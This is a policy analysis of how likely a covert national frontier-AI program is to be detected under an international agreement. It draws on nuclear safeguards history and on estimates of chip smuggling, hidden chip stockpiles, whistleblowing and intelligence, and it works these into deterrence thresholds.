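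The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) gives an unusually detailed record of how inspectors discovered a South Korean plutonium experiment. In November 1997 they detected two particles containing plutonium in samples from the Seoul site. Because the sampling method was new, the agency treated the result with caution and did not raise it with South Korea until December 1999, when South Korea admitted nothing. Further samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea acknowledged the experiment in March 2004, more than six years after the first detection and 22 years after the experiment took place.

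South Korea also turned down two requests to visit its laser laboratory, in December 2002 and April 2003. It declared the laser enrichment in August 2004, after accepting broader inspection powers. The IAEA called the failures to report "a matter of serious concern", but its inspectors found no evidence of a weapons program (Los Angeles Times, 2004). The IAEA's board did not refer the matter to the Security Council.

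An AI inspectorate would face the same difficulty the IAEA faced here. A forbidden training run might be the first sign of a national program, or the work of a few ambitious researchers acting without their ministers' knowledge. If the rules had imposed a heavy automatic penalty on South Korea, its government would have had good reason not to confess.

### Delays and penalties compared

| Program | What membership brought | Time hidden | What exposed it | What followed |
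|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, enrichment | Access to civilian technology | About 9 years | War, a defector, then UN inspectors | Destruction of the program after defeat in a war over Kuwait |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | Others' promises not to build such weapons | About 15 years | An accident raised suspicion and a defector confirmed it | Private pressure, later aid for conversion |
| Iran, Natanz | Access to civilian technology | About 17 years | Exiled opposition group | Sanctions after 4 years |
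| Iran, Fordow | As above | About 3 years | Foreign intelligence | Further sanctions in 2010 |
| North Korea, centrifuges | Fuel oil and the promise of two reactors | About 5 years | Foreign intelligence | Loss of the oil, then open weapons development |
| South Korea, experiments | Access to civilian technology | 4 to 22 years | Inspectors' samples and the state's own declaration | A reprimand |

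South Korea is the only case here in which routine inspectors made the first discovery. Patrick Roberts's *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* covers a wider group of violations and credits the IAEA with detecting only one, in North Korea. Partners in an AI project should therefore not expect visits to declared data centres to provide most of their chance of detecting a covert program.

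The delays also allow a rough estimate of the detection rate h, which earlier examples set at 0.3 a year. Without the South Korean experiments, which ended long before anyone found them, the table has five discoveries in 49 years of hiding, or about 0.1 a year. At this rate, partners would have a 10% chance of finding a one-year program in time, 18% for a two-year program and 26% for a three-year program. They need a 46% chance to deter a member with half of the project, which they would reach only if that member's program took about six years.

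With only five cases, chance alone would leave the true detection rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.2, even if the cases were a fair sample. The starting dates are also uncertain, and most of these programs began when nobody was systematically looking for undeclared sites. Fordow, the most recent site in the table, stayed hidden for the shortest time. But the whole range is below the 0.31 needed to deter a two-year program, so partners who want that rate would have to do considerably better than the governments that watched these five programs.

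### Plans to own the dangerous work jointly

In 1946, a year after the first atomic bombs, a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under-secretary of state, and a board of advisers under David Lilienthal proposed preventing covert weapons programs through common ownership. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. Their report argued that atomic power and atomic weapons needed the same industry and technology. If states ran the plants themselves, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with them.

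Under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, states would keep only work that could not easily lead to a bomb. A national enrichment plant would then be a warning sign as soon as anyone saw it, whatever its stated purpose. The international authority would also spread its own plants over several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the other countries would still have theirs.

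The NPT lets a member enrich uranium if it declares the plant and accepts inspection, so a state caught building one can claim that it was about to declare it, as Iran did. MAGIC's monopoly on frontier systems would work more like the 1946 plan, which would have banned national plants. Forethought's draft falls in between because members could train large models with permission. A ban would not have made Iraq's plant at Tarmiya easier to detect, though, because the site had no air defences or rings of fences and its power came in through an underground cable.

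Nobody knows whether the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have worked. The United States took an amended version to the UN, adding punishments that no state could veto. The Soviet Union refused because it would have had to stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had theirs. In the sharing model's terms, the plan failed at the joining stage, before the compliance stage.

### Urenco and Eurodif

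Two European companies later used shared ownership on a smaller scale. One was Urenco, through which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together. The partners pooled their designs, and none of them is known to have used the technology for a covert weapons program. Britain already had the bomb, and the other two relied on American protection, so none of them had much reason to cheat.

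Urenco's centrifuge technology spread beyond the partnership. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs and supplier lists home in 1975. Pakistan based its enrichment program on them, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iraq's centrifuges also resembled Urenco's early models. Davis and Kay concluded that design information had leaked and that Iraq may also have had active help from abroad.

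The sharing model counts only the help that a member's own covert program gets from the project. The Urenco case suggests that partners should also worry about help to outsiders, who have no share to lose. One employee with the right access was enough to help an outside program, and the partners could do little about it once he had gone home.

Eurodif, founded in 1973, ran a uranium enrichment plant in France. Its foreign shareholders, which included Belgium, Italy and Spain, got enriched uranium, but France kept the technology secret from them. Iran bought an indirect stake of about 10% in 1975 and lent $1 billion for construction. The arrangement looked like a sound way to constrain an unreliable partner, because Iran would have a fuel supply and an investment to protect but no new ability to build a bomb.

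After the revolution of 1979, Iran cancelled its nuclear plans and asked for its money back. When it later wanted the uranium, France refused to deliver any, and the two governments argued over the loan until 1991. Iran started its secret centrifuge work during this dispute, and Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as proof that the country cannot rely on foreign fuel. They had an interest in saying so, and Iran may have wanted centrifuges anyway. But once partners have withheld a country's share, the threat of losing it can no longer deter that country from starting a covert program, and the country has a grievance and a motive to build one as insurance.

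Urenco's partners shared know-how that nobody could take back, while Iran's share in Eurodif was so easy to withhold that it lost its value as a bond. The independent trustee suggested earlier might have helped with Eurodif. Iran would have had to honour its own contracts, but France could not have withheld the uranium over an unrelated dispute.

### Did civilian help restrain states or arm them?

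The NPT's offer of civilian technology reached almost every country in the world, but political scientists disagree about whether it restrained them.

Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries with more agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation were more likely to pursue weapons. Matthew Kroenig studied a narrower and more dangerous kind of help, the transfer of bomb designs or of technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and also linked it to the spread of weapons. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation program, the most widely available source of help. According to Miller's summary, they found that states that received aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek the bomb.

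In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2020) argues that such studies overlook what suppliers got in exchange. After India used civilian assistance in its 1974 nuclear test, most major suppliers began to demand that customers join nonproliferation agreements. Gibbons' case studies of how governments decided whether to join suggest that offering technology was an effective inducement. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt were among those that joined partly for this reason. A state that had joined would face more serious consequences if it later decided to build a bomb.

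Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation has often hampered the growth of developing countries' weapons capacity. If so, the amount that shared technology adds to the covert gain (k) might be small or even negative for some recipients.

Miller tests whether nuclear power is linked to weapons programs. For every country and year from 1954 to 2000, his data record whether the country had a power reactor and whether it started a weapons program the following year. The last column below is calculated from his percentages.

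| | Country-years | Chance of starting a weapons program | Programs started |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| Operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

Miller finds no significant effect of nuclear power on the odds of starting a weapons program in any of his nine main models, and in seven of them the odds are slightly lower for countries with nuclear power. When he includes reactors under construction, countries with nuclear power look more than twice as likely to start a program, but they also tend to be richer and more industrialised. After he controls for this, their odds are about 40% higher, which is not a statistically significant difference. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven.

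The first comparison rests on so few cases that changing one could reverse it. Pakistan's first power reactor began operating eleven months after its weapons program started. If the reactor had started a couple of years earlier, the rate would have been 0.34% for countries with an operating reactor and 0.23% for the rest. Miller acknowledges that the tests have limited statistical power, but argues that an effect as strong as most analysts expected should still have shown up.

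Nuclear power doesn't seem to have helped states finish a bomb either. Of nine countries that sought weapons while they had an energy program, four succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. This result depends on counting North Korea among the countries without one. If Miller counts it as having one, the success rates become 50% and 29%. When he uses other scholars' lists of weapons programs, he finds no clear advantage for countries with energy programs, however he classifies North Korea.

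The studies disagree largely because they measured different kinds of help. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a reactor. Kroenig's sensitive transfers are closer to giving a member the weights and training methods of a frontier system, while a power reactor that runs on imported fuel is more like model access. Kroenig may well be right about sensitive transfers and Miller about power reactors.

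Miller's explanation for his result is directly relevant to a joint AI project. An open energy program teaches a state useful skills, but it also brings in foreign suppliers and safeguards, gives intelligence agencies known sites to watch, and makes the state depend on imports. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries had operating nuclear power programs, but only twelve made the fuel rods that most reactors use. Accepting help could therefore increase the chance of detection and the harm punishment would do, along with what the state could gain from a covert program. A state that wanted to hide a weapons program would often do better without nuclear power, and Iraq, Israel and Syria all sought weapons without it.

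A government that joined a shared AI project in good faith and later decided to cheat would be easier to catch than one that planned to cheat from the start. Its partners would already know its researchers and suppliers, whereas a government that planned ahead could keep the people in its covert program apart from those in the shared project.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA's failure in Iraq led it to look for undeclared sites as well as check declared ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) traces the main reform, the Additional Protocol of 1997, to the discoveries in Iraq and North Korea. A state that accepts the protocol must report much more than its nuclear material, including research on enrichment, uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit other buildings on a nuclear site at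 short notice, take samples, and ask to visit places the state has not declared.

The agency also became more willing to use outside information. Before 1991 its directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies, and Davis and Kay believed the agency would probably have rejected a tip about Iraq if anyone had offered one. Broader access doesn't help inspectors much if they don't know where to go, so the two changes depend on each other.

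South Korea is a good example of the protocol's effect. It refused two requests to visit the laser laboratory while it still could. The protocol came into force there on 19 February 2004, and inspectors entered the laboratory in March. In August, the government declared the enrichment experiments in the first report the protocol required.

But a state has to agree to the protocol, and those with something to hide have the most reason to refuse. Egypt has never accepted it. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times when its relations with the West deteriorated. Suppliers have some power to insist on safeguards. In 1978 the United States made nuclear exports conditional on them at all of a customer's facilities, and the other main suppliers adopted the same rule in 1992. The founders of an AI project could likewise require members to allow access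 to undeclared sites, and this would be much easier before the founders had handed over any benefits than after.

They would also need to write such powers into the first agreement, because reform after a scandal is slow. Iraq's program was discovered in 1991, but the IAEA didn't approve the protocol until 1997, and it didn't apply in South Korea until 2004. Allison and Herzog observe that detection tends to improve in bursts after a crisis, while the technology that helps states hide improves steadily because it has commercial uses.

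### What the historical record leaves out

The table includes only programs that somebody found. It leaves out any program that stayed hidden until its owner closed it, so it probably overstates how well detection worked. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp which found that most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so without others detecting them. Including such programs would lower the estimated rate of 0.1 a year.

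Programs that governments never started are also missing from the data, which makes inspections look less effective than they were. Miller lists 28 countries that had nuclear energy programs between 1945 and 2009 and did not pursue weapons, among them Japan, Sweden and both Germanys. Some may have feared detection or the loss of foreign fuel, while others had nuclear-armed allies or did not want a bomb, but the data do not distinguish these reasons. The governments that did cheat were presumably the ones most confident they could hide it, so their success is weak evidence of how a more cautious government would have fared.

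These cases also understate the danger of false alarms, because they include only covert programs that existed. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, citing chemical, biological and nuclear programs that they believed it was hiding, but search teams later found no active ones. Intelligence agencies had missed a real program before 1991, and Iraq's long record of deception made its later denials hard to believe. If the partners in an AI project had once caught a member cheating, they might not believe its truthful denials later, even after it had closed its program and let inspectors in.

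## How likely a covert AI program is to be found

The weapons programs in the historical record were discovered at a rate of about one for every ten years of hiding. A covert AI program needs chips that only a few companies can make and as much electricity as a town, so it should be easier to notice than a germ laboratory. But it might finish in a year or two, and it leaves no plutonium particles for an inspector to find. No agreement has yet banned such programs, so nobody knows how often inspectors would catch one. Any figure for the detection probability D is a judgement based on how well each search method works and how many chips could go missing.

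### Six ways to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. A state could break such a rule by running forbidden training in a data centre that inspectors know about, or by building a secret one. The working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent ways of catching violations.

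| Approach | How it works | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but they have serious security problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Still in development, though some versions could fit existing machines |
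| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors rerun part of the declared work on trusted machines and check that the total matches the power used | Needs trusted computing clusters and better tests for faked work |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations safely and have a reason to do so | Ready to set up |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Has precedents and needs little preparation |
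| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Has precedents, and a state may be able to act alone |

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one approach could verify compliance by itself. But they expect states to be able to get around the three technical approaches until research has made substantial progress. Partners who signed an agreement today would therefore rely mainly on the other three, which are available now. How well these would work is unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a government needs, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

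Several mediocre detection methods can work well together. If each of the three human approaches had a 25% chance of exposing a program in time, and they failed for unrelated reasons, together they would expose 58% of programs. Adding taps and meters that each had a 50% chance would raise this to 89%. However, taps and meters work only on machines that inspectors have found, so a member with a hidden data centre would still have only a 58% chance of being exposed. Security features could help with hidden sites too, if manufacturers built them into every chip.

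A verification device that reports only whether the work matched its description would also ease the trade-off between inspection and military secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe.

### Following the chips

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. Its plan for detecting violations begins with chip factories, because there are so few of them. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Under the draft, inspectors might put cameras on production lines, count components at each stage and check that manufacturers dispose of the defective ones. Most governments could not falsify this count, because the factories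 are abroad. China is the main exception, since it is developing its own supply chain.

Records get worse once chips leave the factory. US rules require exporters to trace who will eventually use their products, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports gaps in enforcement and calls for stricter checks on intermediaries. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes further rules that the US government adopted in January 2026, when it decided to sell certain chips to China. For example, chipmakers must verify their customers' identities and certify how well receiving sites are protected against theft.

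Chip smuggling gives some idea of how much computing power can get past controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

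Epoch AI reached this figure by blending two estimates. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted, and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling. Its median was about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each was likely to sell, and its median was about 700,000. An earlier study by a Washington think tank, CNAS (2025), had a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone.

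Two alleged schemes account for about 90% of the chip diversion that Epoch AI lists, so the known total would be far smaller if investigators had missed them. Even a careful seller may not notice diversion. Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation of one $120 million order because it was so large, yet the order's 2,400 chips are on Epoch AI's list.

To allow for undiscovered smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that about 25% of smuggling is discovered, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. Using this figure as D would be a mistake, because Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and because it includes smuggling that investigators discovered long after the chips arrived. Smugglers also have to find customers, unlike a government collecting chips for its own use. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so journalists can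 ask sellers for a price.

However, partners would not need to discover every shipment. If a program relied on five separate deliveries, each with a 25% chance of being discovered, the chance of at least one being discovered would be 76%. Whether that discovery exposed the program would depend on how quickly investigators could trace the chips to their final owner.

### How many chips could stay hidden

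MIRI's article on cheating gives a rough guess that inspectors under its draft agreement would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. Some governments might hide chips before the agreement began, or adapt large numbers of gaming processors. The article gives no calculation for this range and says that nobody knows the true figure. The number of missed chips should fall as hidden chips wear out, though MIRI has found no good estimate of how long that takes.

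The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* has a more detailed estimate. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group published it in July as a proposal for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Plan A, the slowdown it recommends, would let computing power grow while holding back new algorithms. The scenario includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's total of around 200 million at that time.

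A reader of AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* quoted a wider range from the scenario's supplement on covert projects. The supplement assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. The group is 80% confident that China could then collect between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, or 200,000 to 2.8 million of the 200 million, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The reader gave the median as 1.5 million, three times the size of the project in the scenario, though this does not allow for later detection. The post acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

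How much a hidden stockpile matters depends on where the agreement sets its limit. The table assumes that each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum, and that the owner can make all the chips work together.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach MAGIC's suggested limit (10²⁴ FLOP) | Time to reach the limit in Forethought's draft (10²⁷ FLOP) |
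|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 2 months |
| 1.5 million | 28 minutes | 19 days |

Even the smallest stockpile of chips in MIRI's range could run enough computation to exceed MAGIC's limit in about three days. Partners who set a strict limit must therefore find much smaller stockpiles than partners who set a loose one.

The partners could look for missing chips much as nuclear inspectors look for missing uranium. Suppose a member owns 30 million H100-equivalents, 15% of the total in the scenario. The partners estimate how many it should have and compare that with what it declares. Their estimate is typically off by 1%, or 300,000. If they accept a 5% false-alarm rate, they have a 10% chance of noticing that 100,000 are missing and a 51% chance if 500,000 are missing. They would almost certainly notice 1.5 million. Halving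 the error would raise the chance of noticing 500,000 from 51% to 95%.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the case for Plan A, estimate that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1% of 200 million is 2 million, enough for four covert projects like the one in the scenario. They also report that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. If these estimates are right, cost is unlikely to stop the partners from checking the known sites.

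### Power, people and intelligence

A large hidden data centre needs electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Newer chips do the same work with less power. Satellites can spot construction, power lines and cooling equipment, but many lawful factories and data centres have these too. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements to the six main approaches because these sources are less robust. They may be most useful for showing inspectors and intelligence agencies where to look.

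A government is unlikely to avoid this problem by linking ordinary devices together. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.

Skilled researchers may be scarcer than chips. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and its author guesses that progress in frontier algorithms would fall to a third of its current rate without the 500 most important people. The author calls these figures gut estimates. Partners could keep track of so few people fairly easily, especially if most of them already worked in the joint project. If a covert program took three years instead of one because it lacked these people, D would rise from 26%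 to 59% at the detection rate of 0.3 a year used earlier. However, a government could train new specialists whom nobody was watching.

MIRI also suggests placing auditors permanently inside organisations that used to do frontier research, to check that they have moved on to other work. Every American nuclear power plant already has two resident government inspectors. Such auditors would learn little about a secret laboratory elsewhere, but they might notice staff leaving to join it.

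Every extra employee is a possible whistleblower. If a program had 500 staff and each had a 0.1% chance of exposing it in any year, the partners would have a 39% chance of hearing about it within a year. Iraq's nuclear program employed about 27,000 people. At the same rate, someone would have come forward every two weeks, but the program stayed hidden for about nine years. A government that chooses its staff carefully and can threaten their families may be able to employ many people with little risk of exposure. Partners could make whistleblowing more likely by offering money and a safe place to live, since a scientist deciding whether to speak out has to think about what happens afterwards.

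Foreign intelligence agencies exposed Iran's plant at Fordow and North Korea's centrifuges, and they can search places that inspectors may not enter. But Baker and colleagues point out that other countries have difficulty checking the agencies' findings, and an agency may refuse to reveal its source even to allies. For deterrence, intelligence is most valuable when it gives inspectors a location they can reach quickly.

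### A program that is found and one that is too small

Supporters of Plan A claim that the partners would probably find a large covert program, which is a claim about D. They also claim, as Rodriguez and Cox put it, that a project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. Falling behind would lower the covert gain, g, but would not affect detection.

The evidence for the first claim is thin. A member of the AI Futures Project told readers that inspectors would very likely have found a project of the scenario's size by 2040 even without the scenario's lie detectors and other new tools, though the team was less sure of this. A reader discussing the scenario with the AI Futures Project estimated that, in a world that had dismantled its advanced chip industry, spies would have an over 70% chance of uncovering a covert project. Both are guesses, and neither is about a program that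 finishes quickly. If the 70% covered a ten-year pause, the detection rate would be about 0.12 a year, close to the rate for historical weapons programs. A two-year program would then have only a 21% chance of being discovered.

A model supports the second claim. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that cutting the computing power available for research to a tenth would make AI progress six times slower during an intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Its 80% range is 3.5 to 8 times. In the scenario, AI research uses about 100 million of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents, which is 200 times as many as the covert project has. If the same relationship held over that difference, the covert project would progress around 60 times more slowly, or between 18 and 120 times using the ends of the range. The relationship may not hold over such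 a large difference, and it doesn't account for discoveries that reach the covert project from outside.

A program this slow might still be worth having as insurance, but it would be unlikely to win a race. If its slowness reduces g from 60 to 20 in the sharing model, the sharing threshold at D = 0.3 falls from an impossible 113% to 20%. If g stayed at 60, the partners would have to raise D from 0.3 to 0.61 to deter a member with a 20% share.

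A small program also gives inspectors more time, but this may not improve D, the chance of finding it before it finishes. A program with a tenth of the chips might take six times as long and be six times harder to find in any given year, which would leave D unchanged.

The value of a slow program also depends on how fast the partners are moving. The AI Futures Project argues that 100,000 hidden processors would bring little advantage under Plan A, where the lawful projects keep growing, but might eventually produce the most capable system in the world if everyone else had stopped. The reader who gave the 70% figure disagrees, because a government that secretly built a better system under Plan A could move it onto the huge lawful data centres and put it in charge of existing robots and drones. In a world without advanced chips or robots, the government would have to build these first, and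 others would see it doing so.

MIRI's author mentions that an international body could learn more about g by running a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as a covert program might have, and seeing how far it got. The author has mixed feelings about this, because the shadow project could create the dangerous system the agreement was meant to prevent. A joint project would already be doing frontier research, so it could test its methods on a limited number of chips at less additional risk. The result would still be only a rough guide, since a government in a hurry might take risks that the joint project would not.

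### Algorithms, leaks and automated research

Inspectors who count chips may miss the most important part of a covert program, its algorithmic research. In a study that MIRI's author cites, about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. A government could hide that many chips in an office. MIRI's author concludes that controls on chips alone would prevent only about a third of such innovations.

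However, finding an idea takes fewer resources than using it. Many innovations need large tests before anyone knows whether they work in a frontier system. MIRI's draft would make these tests harder to hide by requiring developers to report any training run above 10²² FLOP, including its code, so that inspectors could look for unapproved methods. The reporting rule covers only monitored chips, so a covert program could still test its ideas on a hidden stockpile of chips.

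One reader of *AI 2040* thought researchers would probably publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make the rules on giant data centres useless. Another replied that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If the first reader is right, such a method would raise g and lower D, because a much smaller program would then be both dangerous and easy to hide.

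The joint project could also strengthen a covert program by accident. Plan A would require companies to publish their research. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* imagines a company discovering how to make AI systems learn continually on the job, which would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. The AI Futures Project accepts that algorithms spread to covert projects, and cites this as a reason to let computing power grow while restricting new algorithms. It also wants research into how to encourage methods that work well only at a large scale, since a small hidden program could not use them.

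Even if a joint AI project published nothing, its members' researchers would take home what they had learned. If these leaks raised g from 60 to 80, the sharing threshold at D = 0.5 would rise from 40% to 60%, and the project could no longer deter two equal members.

Automated research may be the most serious of these problems because it weakens several detection methods at once. MIRI's author expects verification to become harder once AI systems can drive research themselves, and gives this as one of the main reasons to reach an agreement early. Watching 500 leading scientists would achieve little if a government no longer needed them. A smaller program would also have fewer potential whistleblowers. With 50 staff instead of 500, the chance of a whistleblower exposing the program within a year would fall from 39% to 5%.

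The program might also finish sooner, which leaves less time for any method to detect it. But a government that replaces researchers with AI systems needs chips to run them, so it may have to choose between a small program that progresses slowly and a larger one that inspectors are more likely to notice. As research becomes more automated, partners should expect to depend more on counting chips and less on watching people.

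### Which assumption matters most

The sharing threshold turns these uncertain estimates into a share of the joint project. The low value for D below is 0.25, roughly what the historical detection rate of 0.1 a year would give for a three-year program. The high value, 0.75, is slightly above the reader's guess about espionage. A covert gain of 20 represents a program too small to win, and a gain of 120 represents one that brings more than the whole joint project is worth. The other inputs are the same as before.

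| | Covert gain 20 | Covert gain 60 | Covert gain 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D = 0.25** | 30% | out of reach (150%) | out of reach (330%) |
| **D = 0.5** | none needed | 40% | 100% |
| **D = 0.75** | none needed | 3% | 23% |

If the probability of detecting a covert program (D) is 0.75, a project could deter four equal members even if each overestimated the value of a secret system. It can deter three when D is 0.25, but only if a covert program is worth little to them. At that probability, a government that expects more would cheat even if its partners gave it all the project's benefits.

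The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time from the middle case, where the threshold is 40%. The results depend on the low and high values chosen, so the last column instead shows the effect of making each input 10% worse.

| Input | Threshold with an unfavourable value | Threshold with a favourable value | Increase when the input is 10% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability (0.5) | 150% at 0.25 | 3% at 0.75 | 12 points |
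| Covert gain (60) | 100% at 120 | none needed at 20 | 6 points |
| Joint value (100) | 80% at 50 | 20% at 200 | 4 points |
| Fraction of the share that partners can revoke (1) | 80% at 0.5 | already at its maximum | 4 points |
| Penalty (10) | 50% at 0 | 10% at 40 | 1 point |
| Covert cost (5) | 46% at 2 | 30% at 10 | 1 point |

Detection matters most by either measure, followed by the covert gain. The partners can test their detection methods, for example by asking a member to hide some chips with everyone's consent and seeing whether inspectors find them, but they cannot test what a foreign leader believes a secret lead would be worth. It is therefore safer to aim for a detection probability that works even if the covert gain is high than to assume that hidden programs will be too small to matter.

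The ranking also shows why a faster program is harder to deal with than a leak. In the middle case, the partners have a 50% chance of finding a two-year program, which requires a detection rate of about 0.35 a year. If automated research lets the member finish in one year, D falls to 0.29 and the threshold rises from 40% to 118%, whereas the leak described above raises it to 60%. To restore the original threshold, the partners would need a detection rate of 0.69 a year, about seven times the rate for the historical weapons programs.
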